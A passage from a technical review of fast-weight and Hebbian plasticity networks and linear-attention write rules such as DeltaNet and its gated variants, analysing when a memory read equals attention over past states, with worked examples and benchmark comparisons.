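In a string with four pairs, like the example, picking one of the four digits at random would be wrong about 68 percent of the time. The networks with errors near 60 percent had therefore learned little about which digit belonged to which letter. With 100 units, however, even the plain network almost solved the task, so fast weights were not required, although they allowed a much smaller hidden state to solve it. The experiment also doesn't show that repeated reads in particular help, since Ba and colleagues got similar results when they added passes to the inner loop.

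### A separate plasticity for each connection

In Ba and colleagues' network, every connection changes by the same rule at the same rate. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, let training decide how much each connection should change. The connection from unit i to unit j has a fixed weight w and a Hebbian trace, and a learned coefficient α sets how much the trace counts:

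connection strength = wᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼ Hebbᵢⱼ(t)

Hebbᵢⱼ(t+1) = (1 − η) Hebbᵢⱼ(t) + η xᵢ(t−1) xⱼ(t)

The trace is a running average of the product of the sending unit's activity and the receiving unit's activity one step later. It starts at zero in each episode. Gradient descent sets w, α and η across many episodes. A connection with α = 0 is fixed, one with w = 0 is entirely plastic, and a negative α makes the connection weaken when the activities at its two ends have the same sign.

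In this network, the memory read is the part of each unit's input that arrives through the α × Hebb terms. Each unit adds this part to the input from the fixed weights and applies a nonlinearity to the total, so the network never computes the read separately. An observer who knows w, α and the current traces can still calculate the two parts. The separate coefficients complicate the read because each receiving unit weights the resemblance between past and present activity differently.

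The first experiment tested pattern completion. In each episode the network received five random patterns of 1,000 elements, each +1 or −1. Each pattern lasted ten steps, and the whole set appeared three times in random order. The network then received one of the patterns with half its elements set to zero and had to restore them. The network had 1,001 units and about two million trainable numbers. After about 200 training episodes, fewer than 1 percent of the elements in its output had the wrong sign.

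Miconi and colleagues could not train an ordinary, non-plastic recurrent network or an LSTM to do this. They then made the task easier, showing two patterns of 50 elements for three steps each, and gave both networks 2,050 units. The ordinary recurrent network still failed. The LSTM solved the task imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes, while a plastic network with 51 units brought the error below 0.01 within 2,000 episodes.

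The difference is large, but the task strongly favours plastic connections. A classical Hopfield network can complete such patterns with no training, and five patterns among 1,000 units is far below its capacity. The experiment shows that gradient descent can discover a working associative memory by adjusting the plasticity of individual connections.

In a harder version of the task, the network memorised three greyscale photographs and had to restore the top or bottom half of one of them. Training produced a clear structure in the matrix of separate coefficients. To check whether this structure was an accident of training, Miconi and colleagues trained a network in which all connections shared one learned coefficient, and it performed worse. In a maze task, the shared-coefficient network levelled off at low reward, while the network with separate coefficients kept improving.

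Plasticity is easier to follow in another task, where the network saw one example each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, with their labels, and then had to label a new example of one of them. Only the final layer was plastic. When a character and its label appeared together, the Hebbian rule linked the character's features to the active label unit, and a later character with similar features activated the same unit. Plasticity added 320 parameters to a network of about 111,000, and the network reached 98.3 percent accuracy, close to the best methods of the time.

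The simple trace has the drawback of decaying at every step, even when no input arrives. For the maze and character tasks, Miconi and colleagues instead used Oja's rule, which adds η xⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ Hebbᵢⱼ) to the trace. When the receiving unit's activity xⱼ is zero, the trace doesn't change, so a memory can last indefinitely.

### Letting the network control its writes

Each of these networks writes at every step, whether or not the step contains anything worth keeping. In one image experiment, Ba and colleagues had to supply an extra signal that told the network when to store what it saw. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, trained networks that generate such a signal themselves. They named the method after dopamine, which influences when connections in the brain change. The network has an additional output M(t), a single number here and not a matrix, which replaces the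 fixed rate η:

Hebbᵢⱼ(t+1) = Clip(Hebbᵢⱼ(t) + M(t) xᵢ(t−1) xⱼ(t))

The clip keeps the trace between −1 and 1. When M(t) is zero, the network stores nothing new. When M(t) is negative, the update reverses, so the network can weaken an association it stored earlier.

A reward often arrives after the activity that earned it. A second version handles this delay by collecting the products of activities in a temporary trace E, which fades over a few steps. The network then adds M(t) × E to the lasting trace. A burst of M(t) after a reward can therefore store associations from just before the reward.

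The main test was a guessing game. Each episode used four new cues, each a random string of 20 bits, and one of them was secretly the target. In each round the network saw two cues in succession and had to indicate whether the target was among them. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An episode lasted 200 steps, or about 15 rounds. To do well, the network had to work out the target from its rewards and then recognise it in later rounds.

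Across ten runs, both versions with a self-generated signal learned the game, while plastic networks without the signal and networks with no plasticity failed. Miconi and colleagues suspect that the signal matters most when a network has to link rewards to complex, arbitrary cues. Observers can also plot the signal, a single number per step that shows how strongly the network is writing to its weights. But the plots were hard to interpret because the signal responded to reward in a complicated way that changed over time.

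The gains on real text were small. Miconi and colleagues added plasticity to LSTMs that predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct words higher probability. A standard LSTM scored 104.3, a plastic one 103.8, and the two versions with a self-generated signal 102.7 and 102.5. In a larger model, the signal and plasticity together lowered perplexity from 62.5 to 61.4. These reductions are all less than 2 percent, on a task where an LSTM's ordinary state already provides much of the memory needed.

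Duan, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs*, used a similar signal to control both storing and forgetting. At each step, their network multiplies its plastic weights by 1 − η(t) and adds η(t) times the new Hebbian change, where η(t) is at most 0.2. If η(t) stayed at this maximum, only about 11 percent of a stored item would remain after ten steps. To hold an item through a delay, the network must lower η(t), which also stops it from storing anything new. In a copying task, plastic LSTMs could reproduce a sequence of five items after delays so long that standard LSTMs typically did no better than chance.

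Duan and colleagues also tried a write rule that replaces the receiving unit's activity in the Hebbian rule with the gradient of an internal loss. The network computes this loss from its own outputs, with no access to the correct answer. The Hebbian rule suited tasks that required memory for items and associations. The gradient rule was better when the network had to infer a mathematical function from a few examples.

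### Hebbian Memory Networks

In *H-Mem*, Limbacher and Legenstein kept the plastic connections in a separate module. Small trained networks turn each input fact into a key and a value, and a Hebbian update links the two. Another small network turns a question into a query, which passes through the plastic connections to retrieve a value. That value can feed into a further query, as in the earlier memory networks.

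The update changes the connection from key unit l to value unit k by

γ₊(w_max − W_kl) v_k k_l − γ₋ W_kl k_l²

The first term strengthens connections between active units, but more slowly as they approach the maximum w_max. The second term weakens every connection from an active key unit, so the old value fades when a key returns with a new one.

With three queries per question, this network solved 16 of the 20 bAbI question-answering tasks. Limbacher and Legenstein examined the keys and values for one of the simplest tasks and found that the network had learned to use the person as the key and the place as the value. The query's key was almost identical to the stored key of any sentence about the same person, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, compared with 0.020 for sentences about other people. The returned values likewise matched sentences that named the correct place.

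An extended version reads the memory before it writes. It uses the new fact's key to fetch the value already stored there, combines that value with the new information, and stores the result. This version solved all 20 tasks, with a mean error of 0.6 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for the original. Each figure comes from the best of three runs, chosen by accuracy on separate validation data. Several recent language models also read their memory before writing to it.

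### Write rules in current language models

Like the Neural Turing Machine, the recurrent networks of Ba, Miconi and their colleagues must process a training text in order, because each write depends on earlier reads. Linear attention avoids this by computing all keys, values and queries from the layer's input, which is known in advance for a training text. The computer can then process all the positions within a chunk of text in parallel and pass the memory matrix on to the next chunk. Such a layer replaces softmax attention in a transformer, and the rest of the architecture can stay the same.

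Plain linear attention uses the additive rule of 1992:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The recurrent state Mₜ stays the same size however long the text becomes, while attention needs more memory as the text grows. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the matrix holds 16,384 numbers. A transformer storing separate keys and values would fill that space after 64 positions. The update rule's weakness is that it never removes anything from the matrix, so interference builds up.

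A forget gate λₜ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the matrix before each write:

Mₜ = λₜMₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

In RetNet, the gate is constant, so every item fades at the same rate. Mamba-2 computes the gate from the input, so it can keep the gate near 1 while the stored content is useful and lower it when the content becomes stale. But the gate cannot remove one outdated item without weakening all the others.

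The delta rule makes targeted corrections. Before writing, the layer reads what the memory already returns for the new key, and it stores only the difference from the new value:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + ηₜ(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer computes the strength ηₜ from the input. Suppose the memory returns 10 for a key of length 1, and the text then assigns that key the value 4. The additive rule would make the memory return 14. The delta rule would make it return 4 with ηₜ = 1, or 7 with ηₜ = 0.5. Each delta-rule write is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between vₜ and Mₜ₋₁kₜ, so the layer in effect trains its memory as it processes the text. Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet, the architecture built on this rule, has consistently outperformed the additive rule in language modelling, game playing and other tasks.

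DeltaNet, in turn, has no way to clear its memory broadly, for instance when a text changes subject. Gated DeltaNet, published in 2025, combines the forget gate with the delta rule:

Mₜ = λₜMₜ₋₁ + ηₜ(vₜ − λₜMₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The four rules give different results on the earlier example of two overlapping keys. The network first stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0), then the value −5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). In the table, η is 1 where a rule uses it, and λ is 0.5, a severe setting chosen to make the effect visible.

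| Write rule | Read with the first key (stored value 10) | Read with the second key (stored value −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 7 | 1 |
| With forget gate | 2 | −2 |
| Delta rule | 3.4 | −5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.2 | −5 |

The delta rule returns the newest value exactly, but it reads the older value less accurately than plain addition does. Because the keys overlap, the correction for the second key also changed what the memory returns for the first. If the first pair appeared again, the rule would restore the first read to 10 and shift the second to about −1. Repeating both pairs many times would bring both reads to the correct values, but a text may mention a fact only once. The forget gate reduces interference from the older item by weakening that item.

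### Finer control over forgetting and writing

Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single forget gate with a separate gate for each dimension of the key. If Dₜ is the diagonal matrix of these gates, the rule is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁Dₜ + ηₜ(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁Dₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

An item whose key lies mostly along slowly fading dimensions lasts longer than others. The slow weights produce the key, so they can influence how long the item lasts. The gates also change the direction of stored keys over time. With gates of 1 and 0.5, a key stored as (0.6, 0.8) acts like (0.6, 0.4) one step later, so the query that matches it best is no longer the original key.

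In this rule, ηₜ still controls both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it stores. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate the two. Their rule uses a vector of erase gates bₜ and a vector of write gates wₜ, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁Dₜ + (wₜ⊙vₜ − Mₜ₋₁Dₜ(bₜ⊙kₜ))kₜᵀ

The erase gates select which dimensions of the key the layer uses to look up old content to remove. The write gates select which parts of the new value the layer stores. If all the gates in both vectors are equal, the rule becomes Kimi Delta Attention.

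Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They report that Gated DeltaNet-2 had better overall results than Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, with the clearest gains in retrieval from long texts.

An independent comparison at a smaller scale ranked the rules differently. For *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table shows the loss on held-out text (lower is better) for models trained with an optimiser called Muon. Pure models use only the recurrent layer named in the row, while hybrid models also include some softmax attention layers. Speeds are relative to the fastest run in the study.

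| Write rule | Loss, pure | Loss, hybrid | Training speed, pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 2.334 | 2.299 | 89% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.397 | 2.321 | 95% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.290 | 2.273 | 69% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.415 | 2.345 | 81% |

A transformer with softmax attention in every layer reached a loss of 2.349. Of the four recurrent rules, Kimi Delta Attention had the lowest loss and Gated DeltaNet-2 the highest, and the order was the same with another optimiser. Adding a forget gate to DeltaNet made the loss worse in every matched pair. Each figure comes from a single run, and the best learning rate varied between architectures, so small differences mean little. Still, the results give reason to doubt that each added gate improves a language model at every scale. Irie and Gershman likewise recommend trying both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet on a new task, because the gated version's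 advantage in language modelling may not carry over. They found that forgetting hurt performance in some game environments.

The speed advantage of a fixed-size state appears with longer texts. When Cerruti and colleagues increased the sequence length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time per training step grew 2.9-fold for softmax attention but only 1.1-fold for a pure Gated DeltaNet model. It grew 1.7-fold for a hybrid with softmax attention in one layer out of three. Hybrids lost part of the speed advantage but usually reached a lower loss. In a hybrid, an earlier word can influence the output through a recurrent state, the separate keys and values of a softmax layer, or both.

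## When is a read from fast weights the same as attention over past states?

A network that reads from fast weights never computes a list of read weights, but for many fast-weight memories, the same calculation can be rewritten in a form that includes one.

A read is attention over past states if it equals a sum of past values, each multiplied by one number that depends on the query:

read = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

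The number aᵢ is the effective attention weight of item i. Softmax weights meet this definition, but so do weights that are negative or don't add up to 1.

Almost any vector equals some weighted sum of enough others, so it also matters where the weights come from. If each value has 128 numbers and the text has 1,000 positions, infinitely many lists of weights give the same output. Even in the earlier example with values of 10 and −5, the read of 7 equals both 1 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) and 0.7 × 10 + 0 × (−5). Fitting weights to an output therefore would not settle which items the memory used. The weights must follow from the network's keys, queries and gates by a formula that holds whatever the values are. Each weight aᵢ then has a definite meaning: if vᵢ changed while all keys, queries and gates stayed the same, the read would change by aᵢ times the change in vᵢ.

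### Past hidden states as keys and values

The fast weights of Ba and colleagues are the simplest case with decay. Substituting their update rule, with its decay rate λ and write strength η, into itself once gives

A(t) = ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ + ληh(t−1)h(t−1)ᵀ + λ²A(t−2)

Repeating the substitution back to the start, where the matrix is zero, leaves a sum over all past states. Multiplying that sum by the current state hₛ gives the read:

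A(t)hₛ = Σ ηλ^(t−τ) [h(τ)·hₛ] h(τ)

The sum runs over the past steps τ. Each past state h(τ) is a value, weighted by its dot product with the current state times a factor that shrinks with the state's age. At the usual settings (η = 0.5, λ = 0.95), a state 20 steps older than the newest one needs a dot product 2.8 times as large to get the same weight.

Ba and colleagues used this result to train their networks on batches of sequences, even though every sequence produces a different fast-weight matrix. They kept the past hidden vectors and compared the current state with each of them, which gives the same reads as the matrix. This also takes less computation when a sequence has fewer steps than the network has units.

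The equivalence is exact for each pass of the inner loop, but not for the loop as a whole. Each pass has a different query and therefore its own list of weights. Ba and colleagues expect the weights to concentrate, pass by pass, on the past states that attract the current one. No single list of weights describes the final hidden state, because each pass also includes other steps, such as the nonlinearity. The read is easier to isolate in Munkhdalai and Trischler's network, which passes the slow-weight result and the fast-weight read through separate nonlinearities before adding them.

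A weight on a past state also differs from a weight on a past input, because each state is a mixture of earlier inputs and reads. A large weight on step 30 may therefore retrieve information that entered at step 12. The letter-and-digit test depends on this mixing.

### Attention without the softmax

Linear attention stores separate keys and values, and its unrolled read is the same weighted sum as Kohonen's memory produces, with weights aᵢ = kᵢ·q. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026), an extension of the delta rule, starts from this form.

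Irie and Gershman derive the result in the other direction, starting from a transformer and removing the softmax. Let K and V be matrices whose columns are the stored keys and values. The read for a query q is then V(Kᵀq), which compares q with every key and adds up the values, weighted by the results. Because matrix multiplication is associative, (VKᵀ)q gives the same output. K and V grow with the text, but VKᵀ has a fixed size. A transformer without a softmax can therefore do only what a fixed-size matrix can, even though it keeps every key and value. Irie and Gershman point out that Ba and colleagues published this derivation for the special case of hidden states in 2016, four years before the linear transformer made it well known.

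With softmax, the regrouping works only approximately, because the exponential is applied to each score separately. The exponential of a score x is 1 + x + x²/2 + ..., and each term is a dot product between vectors built from the key and the query. For keys of 128 numbers, the terms up to x² need vectors of 1 + 128 + 128² = 16,513 numbers, and an exact match needs infinitely many. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, note that linear attention can approach softmax attention as closely as desired in this way. Irie and Gershman report that a related approximation, which uses random features, has not performed well in practice.

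The original linear transformer kept one property of the softmax. It passed keys and queries through a function φ with positive outputs and divided each score by the total:

aᵢ = φ(kᵢ)·φ(q) / Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)·φ(q)

These weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer only has to keep a running sum of the vectors φ(k) next to its matrix to compute the total. Later models dropped the division, which can be numerically unstable and turned out to be unnecessary.

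Many later models also dropped the positive function. DeltaNet as trained by Yang, Wang and colleagues uses SiLU, an activation function whose output can be slightly negative. A key and a query can therefore have a negative dot product, which subtracts the item's value from the read. They chose SiLU because it performed best, but the differences were small. A 340-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 28.24 on Wikipedia text with SiLU and 28.03 with a positive function, and its average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests was the same with both.

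### What a forget gate does to the weights

A forget gate multiplies the whole matrix at every step, so an old item carries the product of all the gates since its write:

aᵢ = λᵢ₊₁ × λᵢ₊₂ × … × λₜ × (kᵢ·q)

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) gives this form for Mamba-2. A gate that stays at 0.99 leaves an item with 13 percent of its original weight after 200 steps. Each gate shrinks all older items by the same factor, so it reduces their weight relative to newer items but not relative to one another.

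Their recall tests with models of 1.3 billion parameters fit this formula. When a model had to recall a passkey hidden in repetitive filler, Mamba-2's accuracy fell from 99.2 percent at 1,000 tokens to 30.4 percent at 8,000, while DeltaNet, which has no such gate, scored 98.8 percent at 8,000. When the filler was real essays and the model had to recall a number, Mamba-2 did better, scoring 56.2 percent at 4,000 tokens to DeltaNet's 18.6. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh attribute the first result to Mamba-2's memory decaying too fast, and the second to DeltaNet's inability to clear its memory.

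### Unrolling the delta rule

In the additive memories, nothing that the network writes after an item changes how well the item's key matches a query. The delta rule is different, because each write also removes part of what the memory held. Collecting the terms that contain the old matrix puts the gated delta rule into this form:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁Rₜ + ηₜvₜkₜᵀ, with Rₜ = λₜ(I − ηₜkₜkₜᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeated substitution then gives the effective attention weight:

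aᵢ = ηᵢ kᵢᵀ Rᵢ₊₁ Rᵢ₊₂ … Rₜ q

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left, starting with the query and the newest item. The newest item's weight is ηₜ times the dot product of its key with the query. Subtracting that weight times the newest key from the query, then multiplying the result by λₜ, gives the query for the previous item. The same steps repeat back to the first item. When the keys have length 1 and η is 1, each subtraction removes the query's component along that key. An old item's weight therefore depends on how well its key matches what remains of the query after the subtractions for all later keys.

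The overlapping keys from before, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), show the effect. Let λ and η both be 1. For the query k₁, the second item's weight is the query's dot product with k₂, which is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6k₂ from the query leaves (0.64, −0.48), and the dot product of this vector with k₁ gives the first item's weight, 0.64. The table adds two more queries.

| Query | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Read if v₁ = 10 and v₂ = −5 |
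|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| (0, 1) | −0.48 | 0.8 | −8.8 |

The query k₂ returns exactly v₂, because the subtraction leaves nothing of the query for the older item to match.

The negative weight on v₁ in the last row comes from the second write. Just before that write, the memory returned 0.6v₁ for the key k₂, so the delta rule stored v₂ − 0.6v₁ under k₂ to make later reads with k₂ return v₂. The query (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.8 with k₂, so it returns 0.8v₂ − 0.48v₁, even though neither the keys nor the query have negative entries. A purely additive memory would give v₁ a weight of zero here because the query is orthogonal to k₁.

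The read of −8.8 also lies outside the range of the two stored values. A softmax read can never do this, because a weighted average always falls between the smallest and largest values it combines.

Later writes change the weights of earlier items. When the text repeats the first pair, the read for the query k₂ shifts to about −1, as noted earlier. This is because the repeated mention of 10 has a weight of 0.6, the value −5 has 0.64, and the first mention of 10 has −0.384. The two mentions of 10 have the same key and value, but the repeated one raises the output while the first lowers it. Their weights add up to 0.216, which doesn't show that two larger effects mostly cancel. Adding their absolute values instead would make the fact look more important than its net effect.

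### Two exact accounts of the same read

The delta rule has another unrolled form, in which the weights are plain dot products again. Yang, Wang and colleagues define a "pseudo" value for each item, which is the correction that the layer actually wrote:

uᵢ = ηᵢ(vᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁kᵢ)

Without a forget gate, the read is then the sum of the terms (kᵢ·q)uᵢ, as in linear attention. In the example with two items, u₁ is 10 and u₂ is −5 − 6 = −11. The query k₁ returns 1 × 10 + 0.6 × (−11) = 3.4, the same as 0.64 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5). A forget gate multiplies each term by all the gate values since its write and applies the correction to the decayed memory.

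Both accounts are exact, but the interaction between items appears in the weights in one and in the values in the other. With the original values, each weight depends on everything written after the item. With the corrected values, each weight depends only on the item's own key, the query and any forget gates, but the value depends on everything written before the item. A plot of the dot products kᵢ·q would look like an ordinary attention map, but it would show how strongly the query retrieves past corrections, which can differ greatly from the values the layer computed for those positions.

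The accounts also differ on what a read would return if an item had never been written. Without the second write, the query k₁ would return 10. With it, the query returns 3.4. Measured on the original values, the second item contributes −3, and subtracting that from 3.4 gives only 6.4. The missing 3.6 is what the second write erased from the first item. Measured on the corrected values, the second item contributes −6.6, and subtracting that gives the right answer, 10. This method is reliable only for the most recent write, because removing an older write would change the corrections that came after it.

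An item can even determine a read without contributing anything to the sum. A write with the value zero and a strength of 1 clears whatever the memory held under its key. Its term in the weighted sum is zero however large its weight, and it affects the read only by lowering the weight on older items. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh mention that the write strength can also range up to 2, which lets the layer track a changing state. With a strength close to 2, a write of zero nearly reverses the sign of what the memory returns for that key. After several such writes, the sign shows whether their number was odd or even. This sign is part of the weight on the older items, so a list of each item's contribution would show only zeros for the writes that produced it.

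Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the matrix of weights on the original values could interest researchers who study how recurrent networks work. Their printed formula for a single weight omits the write strength ηᵢ, although their matrix version includes it. They avoid computing the matrix in training because their method requires a matrix inverse, and the computation for that grows with the cube of the sequence length. For one chosen query, the right-to-left procedure gives all the weights using one dot product and one subtraction per past item, which is roughly twice the computation that ordinary attention scores need.

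### From positions back to words

An effective attention weight measures how a stored value affects a read when everything else is held fixed. But an earlier word also affects the key the layer stores that value under, the gates, and, through the layers below, the later keys and queries. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for scoring how much each input token contributed to a language model's output, also accounts for these other effects in Gated DeltaNet. It works backwards from a read through every earlier memory update. At each update, it assigns part of the score to the value, the key, the forget gate and the write strength, then traces these parts back to the input tokens.

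Including these routes requires a choice, because when the memory and the query both change, the change in their product can be divided between them in more than one way. *DeltaTrace* compares the network's activity with a reference, computes two such divisions and averages them. Its scores cover more of the influence than effective attention weights do, but they depend on the reference and the averaging, whereas the weights follow from the layer's equations alone.

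Positions also don't correspond exactly to words, because Gated DeltaNet and similar layers compute their keys, values and queries with a short convolution that mixes each position with a few positions before it. A large weight on one position may therefore retrieve the word before it. In tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, adding convolutions to a DeltaNet with 340 million parameters lowered its perplexity from 29.08 to 28.24 and raised its accuracy at extracting facts from PDF documents from 4.5 to 12.8 percent.

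After the read, the layer normalises the result and multiplies it by an output gate. The contributions still add up to the read, but how much each one adds to the layer's output depends on the others, because normalisation divides by the magnitude of the total.

### When one item needs several weights

In DeltaNet, an item's weight is the same for every number in its value. Nazari and Rusch (2026) explain why in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*. Each row of the memory matrix holds the content for one number of the value, and the same matrix transforms every row at each step because it depends only on the key and the write strength. Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate, which also affects every row equally.

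Gates on the key dimensions preserve this property. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forget gate for each key dimension, which makes the weights more complicated to calculate, but each item still has a single weight. Gated DeltaNet-2 also has gates on the value side, but Cerruti and colleagues explain that these act only on the new value as the layer writes it. The read is therefore a sum of gated values, each with one weight.

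The original Mamba is an exception because some components of a stored value decay faster than others. After a while, a past item might retain 80 percent of its strength in one component of the output and 10 percent in another. Mamba-2 replaced these separate decay rates with a single gate for the whole matrix, so its reads are exactly attention.

Published descriptions of Gated Linear Attention, another recurrent layer, differ on where its gates go. Yang, Wang and colleagues put them on the key side, which gives one weight per item. Irie and Gershman's table puts them on the value side, which would give one weight for each number in the value. The key-side version is safer to follow because Yang is also the first author of the paper that introduced the layer.

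### Separate plasticity for each connection

Plastic networks with a learned coefficient on every connection depart further from attention. In the networks of Miconi and colleagues, unit j receives the activity of unit i through a fixed weight plus αᵢⱼ times a Hebbian trace. Unrolling the trace gives the first line below. Multiplying it by the coefficients and the current activities gives the second, which is the plastic part of the input to unit j:

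Hebbᵢⱼ(t) = Σₛ c(s) xᵢ(s−1) xⱼ(s)

Σᵢ αᵢⱼ Hebbᵢⱼ(t) xᵢ(t−1) = Σₛ c(s) [Σᵢ αᵢⱼ xᵢ(s−1) xᵢ(t−1)] xⱼ(s)

The sums run over the steps s before t, and c(s) = η(1−η)^(t−1−s) is the decay. The past state x(s) is the value, the state just before it is the key, and the network's latest state is the query. The expression in square brackets measures how well key and query match. It contains αᵢⱼ, so a past state generally has a different weight for each receiving unit j instead of a single weight shared by all units.

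For example, suppose a network has two units, each with a plastic connection only to itself, with a coefficient of 1. The stored key is (1, 1), the stored value is (1, 1), and the query is (1, −1). Leaving out the decay, the past state has a weight of 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, so the read is (1, −1). Multiplying the stored value by a single number could not give this result. If all four connections had the same coefficient, the key-query products, 1 and −1, would cancel for both units and the read would be zero.

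The exception is a coefficient matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of one another. Each coefficient is then a product gᵢrⱼ of a number for the sending unit and a number for the receiving unit. The factor rⱼ moves outside the brackets:

Σᵢ αᵢⱼ xᵢ(s−1) xᵢ(t−1) = rⱼ Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢ(s−1) xᵢ(t−1)

The remaining sum is the same for every receiving unit, so each past state has a single weight. Each gᵢ determines how much unit i counts in the match, and each rⱼ rescales unit j of the finished read by a fixed amount. If all the coefficients are equal, this rescaling is also the same for every unit.

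A matrix of higher rank is a sum of rank-one matrices, so the read is a sum of several attention reads over the same past states. Each has its own way of measuring the match and its own rescaling. A coefficient matrix of rank 3 needs three weights per past state, and a full matrix for 100 units may need 100. An observer could use the rank of a trained matrix to decide how many attention maps to plot, or check whether a few of them account for nearly all the read.

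Training does not push the coefficients towards rank one, and the poorer results with a shared coefficient suggest that weighting a past state differently for each neuron is useful. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) adds the same kind of plasticity to a transformer's feedforward layers, but multiplies each Hebbian change by a learned coefficient when it is written instead of when it is read. Because the coefficients stay fixed while the network runs, they factor out of the sum, and the conclusion is the same.

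The decay can also give a past state one weight per neuron, even if all the coefficients are equal. With Oja's rule, the trace on a connection is multiplied by 1 − ηxⱼ² at each step, so active units lose old content faster than less active ones.

If a network limits the size of its traces, as the Backpropamine networks of Miconi and colleagues do, a trace can stop being a sum of past products. As long as no trace reaches its limit, the sum holds and the read can be unrolled into attention over past states. Once a trace reaches its limit, the network discards part of an update, and how much it discards depends on what the connection already held.

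The table applies the definition to each kind of memory. The last row covers memories with more than one layer of changing weights, where a nonlinearity between the layers prevents the unrolling.

| Memory | One weight per past item? | What the weight depends on, besides the item's key and the query |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Yes, never negative and adding up to 1 | All the other keys |
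| Slot memory | Yes for each row, but a row may mix several writes | The other rows and any location-based steps |
| Fast weights of Ba and colleagues | Yes, separately for each pass of the inner loop | The item's age |
| Linear attention with normalisation | Yes, never negative and adding up to 1 | All the other keys |
| Linear attention without normalisation | Yes | Nothing else |
| RetNet, Mamba-2 | Yes | The forget gates since the write |
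| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | Yes | The item's write strength, and all keys, write strengths and forget gates since |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Yes | The same, with a forget gate for each key dimension |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | Yes, on the gated value | All keys, erase gates and forget gates since the write |
| Original Mamba | No, one for each number in the value | The decay rates of that number |
| Plastic network, equal coefficients, simple trace | Yes | The item's age |
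| Plastic network, separate coefficients | No, one per neuron, unless the coefficient matrix has rank one | The item's age and the coefficients of that neuron's connections |
| Plastic network with limited traces | Only while no trace reaches its limit | As for the same network without limits |
| Memory with several changing layers | No, in general | Not applicable |

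## Do trained networks really look things up this way?

Unrolling a read shows how much weight each past item gets, but not why. In linear attention, training could make the dot product of key and query large for the one item that answers a question. It could also make the product nearly the same for every item, in which case the layer returns an average and doesn't look anything up.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether trained networks look things up by content. One found attention in recurrent networks whose design doesn't include it, while the other found little sign of lookup in layers designed to store and fetch key-value pairs.

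### Attention built from gates

Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, studied a recurrent network without fast weights that carries only a vector of unit activities from one step to the next. At each step, every hidden unit multiplies its old activity by a fixed number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a new input. There is one gate before the hidden units and another after them. Each gate computes pairs of weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies the two sums in each pair. A linear readout then adds up the products from the second gate.

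These parts are enough to compute linear attention exactly. In the earlier example with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (2, −1), the outer product has the entries 1.2, 1.6, −0.6 and −0.8. The input gate can produce each entry by multiplying one component of the value by one component of the key. Four hidden units with λ = 1 each add one entry to their previous activity, so together they accumulate the memory matrix over time. Two more units with λ = 0 hold only the current query. The output gate multiplies each entry of the matrix by the matching component of the query, and the readout sums the products in each row to give the memory read Mq.

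For inputs of *d* numbers, this construction needs *d*² units for the matrix and *d* for the query. A smaller version works if the teacher's value matrix is invertible. The output of linear attention depends on the key and query matrices only through their product, so the network can use the values as keys and compensate by changing the queries. The memory matrix is then symmetric and has only *d*(*d* + 1)/2 independent entries.

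### What training found

To test whether training produces this solution, Zucchet and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units to imitate a linear attention layer with random weights and inputs of four numbers. After training, many connections had shrunk to zero, and 86 of the 100 units could be removed without changing what the network computed. Of the remaining 14, ten had λ = 1 and four had λ = 0. This is the smaller construction, which uses 4 × 5/2 = 10 units for the key-value products and four for the query.

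The count alone would be weak evidence, so Zucchet and colleagues also checked what the units contained. A linear formula recovered the teacher's key-value products from the ten units and its queries from the other four, almost without error. They then compared the network with its teacher outside the range of the training data. Both use only sums and products, so each computes a polynomial when given a single input, and two polynomials with the same coefficients agree on every input. The coefficients differed by less than 0.04 percent.

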